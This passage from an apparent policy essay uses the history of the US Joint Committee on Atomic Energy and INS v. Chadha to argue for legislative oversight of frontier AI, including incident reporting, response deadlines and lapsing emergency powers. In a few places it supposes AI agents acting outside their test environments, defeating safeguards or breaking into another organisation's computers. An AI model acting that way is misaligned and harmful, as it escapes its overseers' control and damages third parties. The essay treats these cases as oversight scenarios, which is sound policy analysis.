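The committee's knowledge came from a legal right. The 1946 act required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed" of the commission's activities, so the agency had to provide information without being asked. In 1954, Congress extended the duty to the Defense Department's atomic work and required every other agency to supply whatever the committee requested on the subject. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where they were. He found out after joining the joint committee in 1971.

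The committee did not always receive the information it had a right to. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the agency from 1953, withheld some of it because he also advised President Eisenhower in confidence. The committee got its way partly through its other powers. Its senators held the hearings on nominations to the agency, and they agreed to confirm Strauss's successor, John McCone, only after he assured them that he shared their view of how to run it. McCone later supported the committee's programmes even when they conflicted with the president's budget policy.

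The committee could also intervene before a decision took effect, during waiting periods listed in its own account (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1974). The agency had to submit civil nuclear agreements with other countries and wait 30 days while Congress was in session. Some pricing decisions and contract terms required a 45-day wait. Military agreements required 60 days, during which both chambers could block them by a resolution that did not need the president's signature. The committee could waive some of these periods to let a decision go ahead quickly. It seldom needed a formal veto, because officials usually settled disagreements with it first.

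From 1957 the committee used spending bills to start projects that the president opposed. The Eisenhower administration did not want a new plutonium reactor at Hanford, in Washington state, but in 1958 the committee secured $145 million for one and insisted on a design that could later generate electricity. Eisenhower signed the bill, and the reactor started up at the end of 1963. The committee had made a reluctant government carry out a large project, which British select committees can't do.

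After the 1946 act, the committee was fairly passive until late 1949, and became forceful as its members gained experience and confidence. It also had an advantage that an AI committee would lack. The government owned the country's nuclear materials and controlled the research, so an agency required to tell the committee everything it knew could tell it almost everything there was to know. An AI agency under the same duty could pass on only what private developers had told it.

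### Promotion of the industry and abolition

The committee used its power mainly to make the nuclear programme larger and faster. Its members shared what the Congressional Research Service calls an "unswerving dedication" to developing nuclear power. According to Power Magazine's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 3*, a hostile history of the period, their criticism of the agency was usually that it moved too slowly.

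People also moved between the committee, the agency and the industry. James Ramey worked for the agency, became the committee's executive director in 1956 and returned to the agency as a commissioner in the 1960s. Chet Holifield, one of the committee's longest-serving leaders, became a lobbyist for General Electric after leaving Congress. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry".

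Industry capture is only part of the explanation. Most members believed in nuclear power from the start, and the law required the agency both to promote and to regulate it. But the committee's structure made these beliefs harder to challenge. It worked largely in secret for many years, no rival committee could hold hearings on the subject with the same information, and many decisions came out of private negotiations with officials. A committee on frontier AI could have the right to information without sole control of the subject, so that other committees could question its judgement.

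Public concern about reactor safety and the spread of nuclear weapons weakened the committee in the 1970s. In 1974, Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and separated regulation from promotion, and the House gave another committee a role in overseeing civil nuclear power. Congress abolished the joint committee in 1977.

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-110* (1977) abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy but preserved the right to information, requiring the energy secretary and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission to keep the responsible committees of both chambers "fully and currently informed". Congress evidently thought this duty was worth keeping without concentrating power in one committee.

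### Why American committees lost the veto

The Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) made the old committee's strongest power unconstitutional. Jagdish Chadha, a student born in Kenya, had stayed in the United States after his visa expired. An immigration judge let him remain, but the law allowed either chamber of Congress to overrule such decisions, and the House did so in 1975.

The court held, by seven votes to two, that the House had in effect legislated, because its vote changed Chadha's legal rights. Under the US Constitution, both chambers must pass legislation and then present it to the president, who can veto it. One chamber can't skip those steps, so a committee can't either. A dissenting judge, Byron White, counted nearly 200 statutory provisions that the ruling would invalidate.

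Congress can still lawfully require an agency to submit a decision and wait 30 days before acting on it, provided that only a new law can block the decision. Agencies also often respect a committee's objections informally, because Congress controls their budgets. A committee on AI could use both methods against an American regulator, but it could not legally forbid the regulator to act.

Parliamentary systems generally have no equivalent barrier. The British parliament can give a veto to one chamber, as it does for delegated legislation, or even to one committee. Since 2011 the chancellor has needed the Treasury Committee's consent to appoint the head of the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts. However, the governing party usually has a majority on such committees, so a veto is useful only if some of that party's members will defy ministers. In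 the United States, the president's opponents often control Congress and would gladly use such vetoes, but the Constitution does not allow them.

### Powers short of a veto

A legislature could instead require developers to notify a committee of serious incidents. These could include cases where a model acts outside its test environment without permission or defeats a safeguard, even if no one is hurt. Developers would send the committee's vetted staff a copy of the report they sent to the regulator. California's SB 53 has a weaker requirement. From 2027, the state's emergency services office must report to legislators once a year, but the figures will be anonymised and combined, so legislators will not learn from the report which company had an incident.

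This duty would also avoid the problem that stopped the culture committee. Like the EU AI Act, it could apply to any company that offers a model in the country, and a regulator could fine the company for not answering, even if its chief executive was abroad. The regulator would still be unable to enforce the duty against a developer with no business in the country.

A second law could set a deadline for the government to act on a committee's recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing. British governments already undertake to reply to reports, but nothing happens if they are late. The Climate Change Act 2008 goes further by requiring the government to answer an annual progress report from the Climate Change Committee, an expert body, by a date fixed in the act. For AI, parliament could also require a vote in the chamber whenever ministers refused a recommendation or missed the deadline,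 though ministers could still win it.

Parliament could also make emergency powers over AI lapse unless a committee reviewed them and the chamber then voted to keep them. An expiry date puts more pressure on a government than the fixed review dates in French law. In 2015 part of the US Patriot Act expired before Congress had agreed on a replacement. The next day Congress passed one that ended the government's bulk collection of telephone records.

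The chamber should make the final decision. If a power lapsed whenever the committee failed to finish its review, a few members could cancel it by doing nothing. Such a lapse would probably also be unconstitutional in the United States after *Chadha*. The expiry date should apply only to the government's powers, not to developers' safety duties.

### From incident to decision

Suppose a developer discovers that one of its agents has broken into another organisation's computers. With all three measures in force, the response might run as follows:

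| Day | Step | If the step is missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Developer discovers the break-in | – |
| 3 | Developer notifies the regulator and the committee | The regulator can fine the developer |
| 4 | Regulator suspends use of the model for 28 days | The model stays in use |
| 10 | Committee questions the developer and the regulator | No automatic effect |
| 17 | Committee reports and recommends a new containment rule | The chamber votes on the suspension without its advice |
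| 32 | Chamber votes on extending the suspension | The suspension lapses |
| 47 | Government makes the rule or publishes its reasons for refusing | The chamber votes automatically |
| 61 | Chamber votes on whether to require the rule, if ministers have not made it | The government's decision stands |

These dates are illustrative, and the committee's deadline would be hard to meet. The Australian joint committee took 53 days to send its first advice, although its subject was far broader. A standing committee with its own specialists could plausibly produce a short report on one incident in two weeks. The suspension would have to cover a company's internal use of the model, or it would miss accidents during testing. The suspension would also be expensive if the alarm proved false.

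The process takes two months. If the length of the cyber tasks that leading models can finish keeps doubling every five months, it would grow by about a third in that time. By comparison, OpenAI told the Australian government about the June breach of the Medicare website after 84 days, and ministers announced a regulator after 145. The two months are counted from when the developer discovers the problem, and OpenAI may not have discovered the breach at once, so the comparison slightly favours the timetable.

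A parliamentary recess could disrupt these dates. The atomic committee's waiting periods ran only while Congress was in session, which protected the committee's right to object but could delay a decision by weeks. Counting calendar days would be safer for an AI accident. The committee could meet during a recess, and the law could require the chamber to return for the vote on the suspension.

### Why each measure needs a short law

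A committee can ask developers to report accidents, but it can't fine those that don't. The Commons could resolve that ministers should reply within 30 days, but a government with a majority could ignore or reverse the resolution. Only a statute can give a regulator the power to suspend a model, and the same statute would have to set an expiry date for that power.

The atomic committee's history supports putting such duties in law. According to a 1975 memorandum quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the agency might have ignored its duty to inform the committee if a resolution, rather than a law, had created it.

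Such a law could be short. The provision that set out the atomic committee's main powers in 1946 had four sentences. An AI version would need more, because it would have to define a frontier developer and a serious incident, name a regulator and set penalties, but it could still be a small fraction of the length of the EU AI Act. However, a law with those parts would already be a modest framework law. It would give committees more force, but it would not show that they can do without legislation.

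### Whether publicity is enough

Supporters of committee oversight can reply that companies fear bad publicity more than being held in contempt. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic came to the Commons in October 2026 at the committee's invitation. Zuckerberg would not answer questions in London, but he responded within hours when the committee published his company's emails. Evans reports the lawyer Alex Horne's argument that committees should spend their time questioning ministers and public bodies instead of pursuing reluctant individuals. This is good advice for many inquiries, since a deputy who is willing to appear may know more than a reluctant chief executive.

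Publicity works best when a company can easily repair the damage by sending a witness, apologising or publishing a document. It is less likely to make a developer delay a profitable model while its competitors release theirs. Companies can also choose how they respond to criticism. Zuckerberg answered with a post, which gave members no chance to question him, and the culture committee considered one of the post's main claims untrue.

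Committees can also publicise only what they know about. The culture committee concluded that Facebook "acts only when serious breaches become public", and a company like that has a reason to keep its breaches secret. No Australian committee could embarrass OpenAI about the Medicare breach until the company disclosed it.
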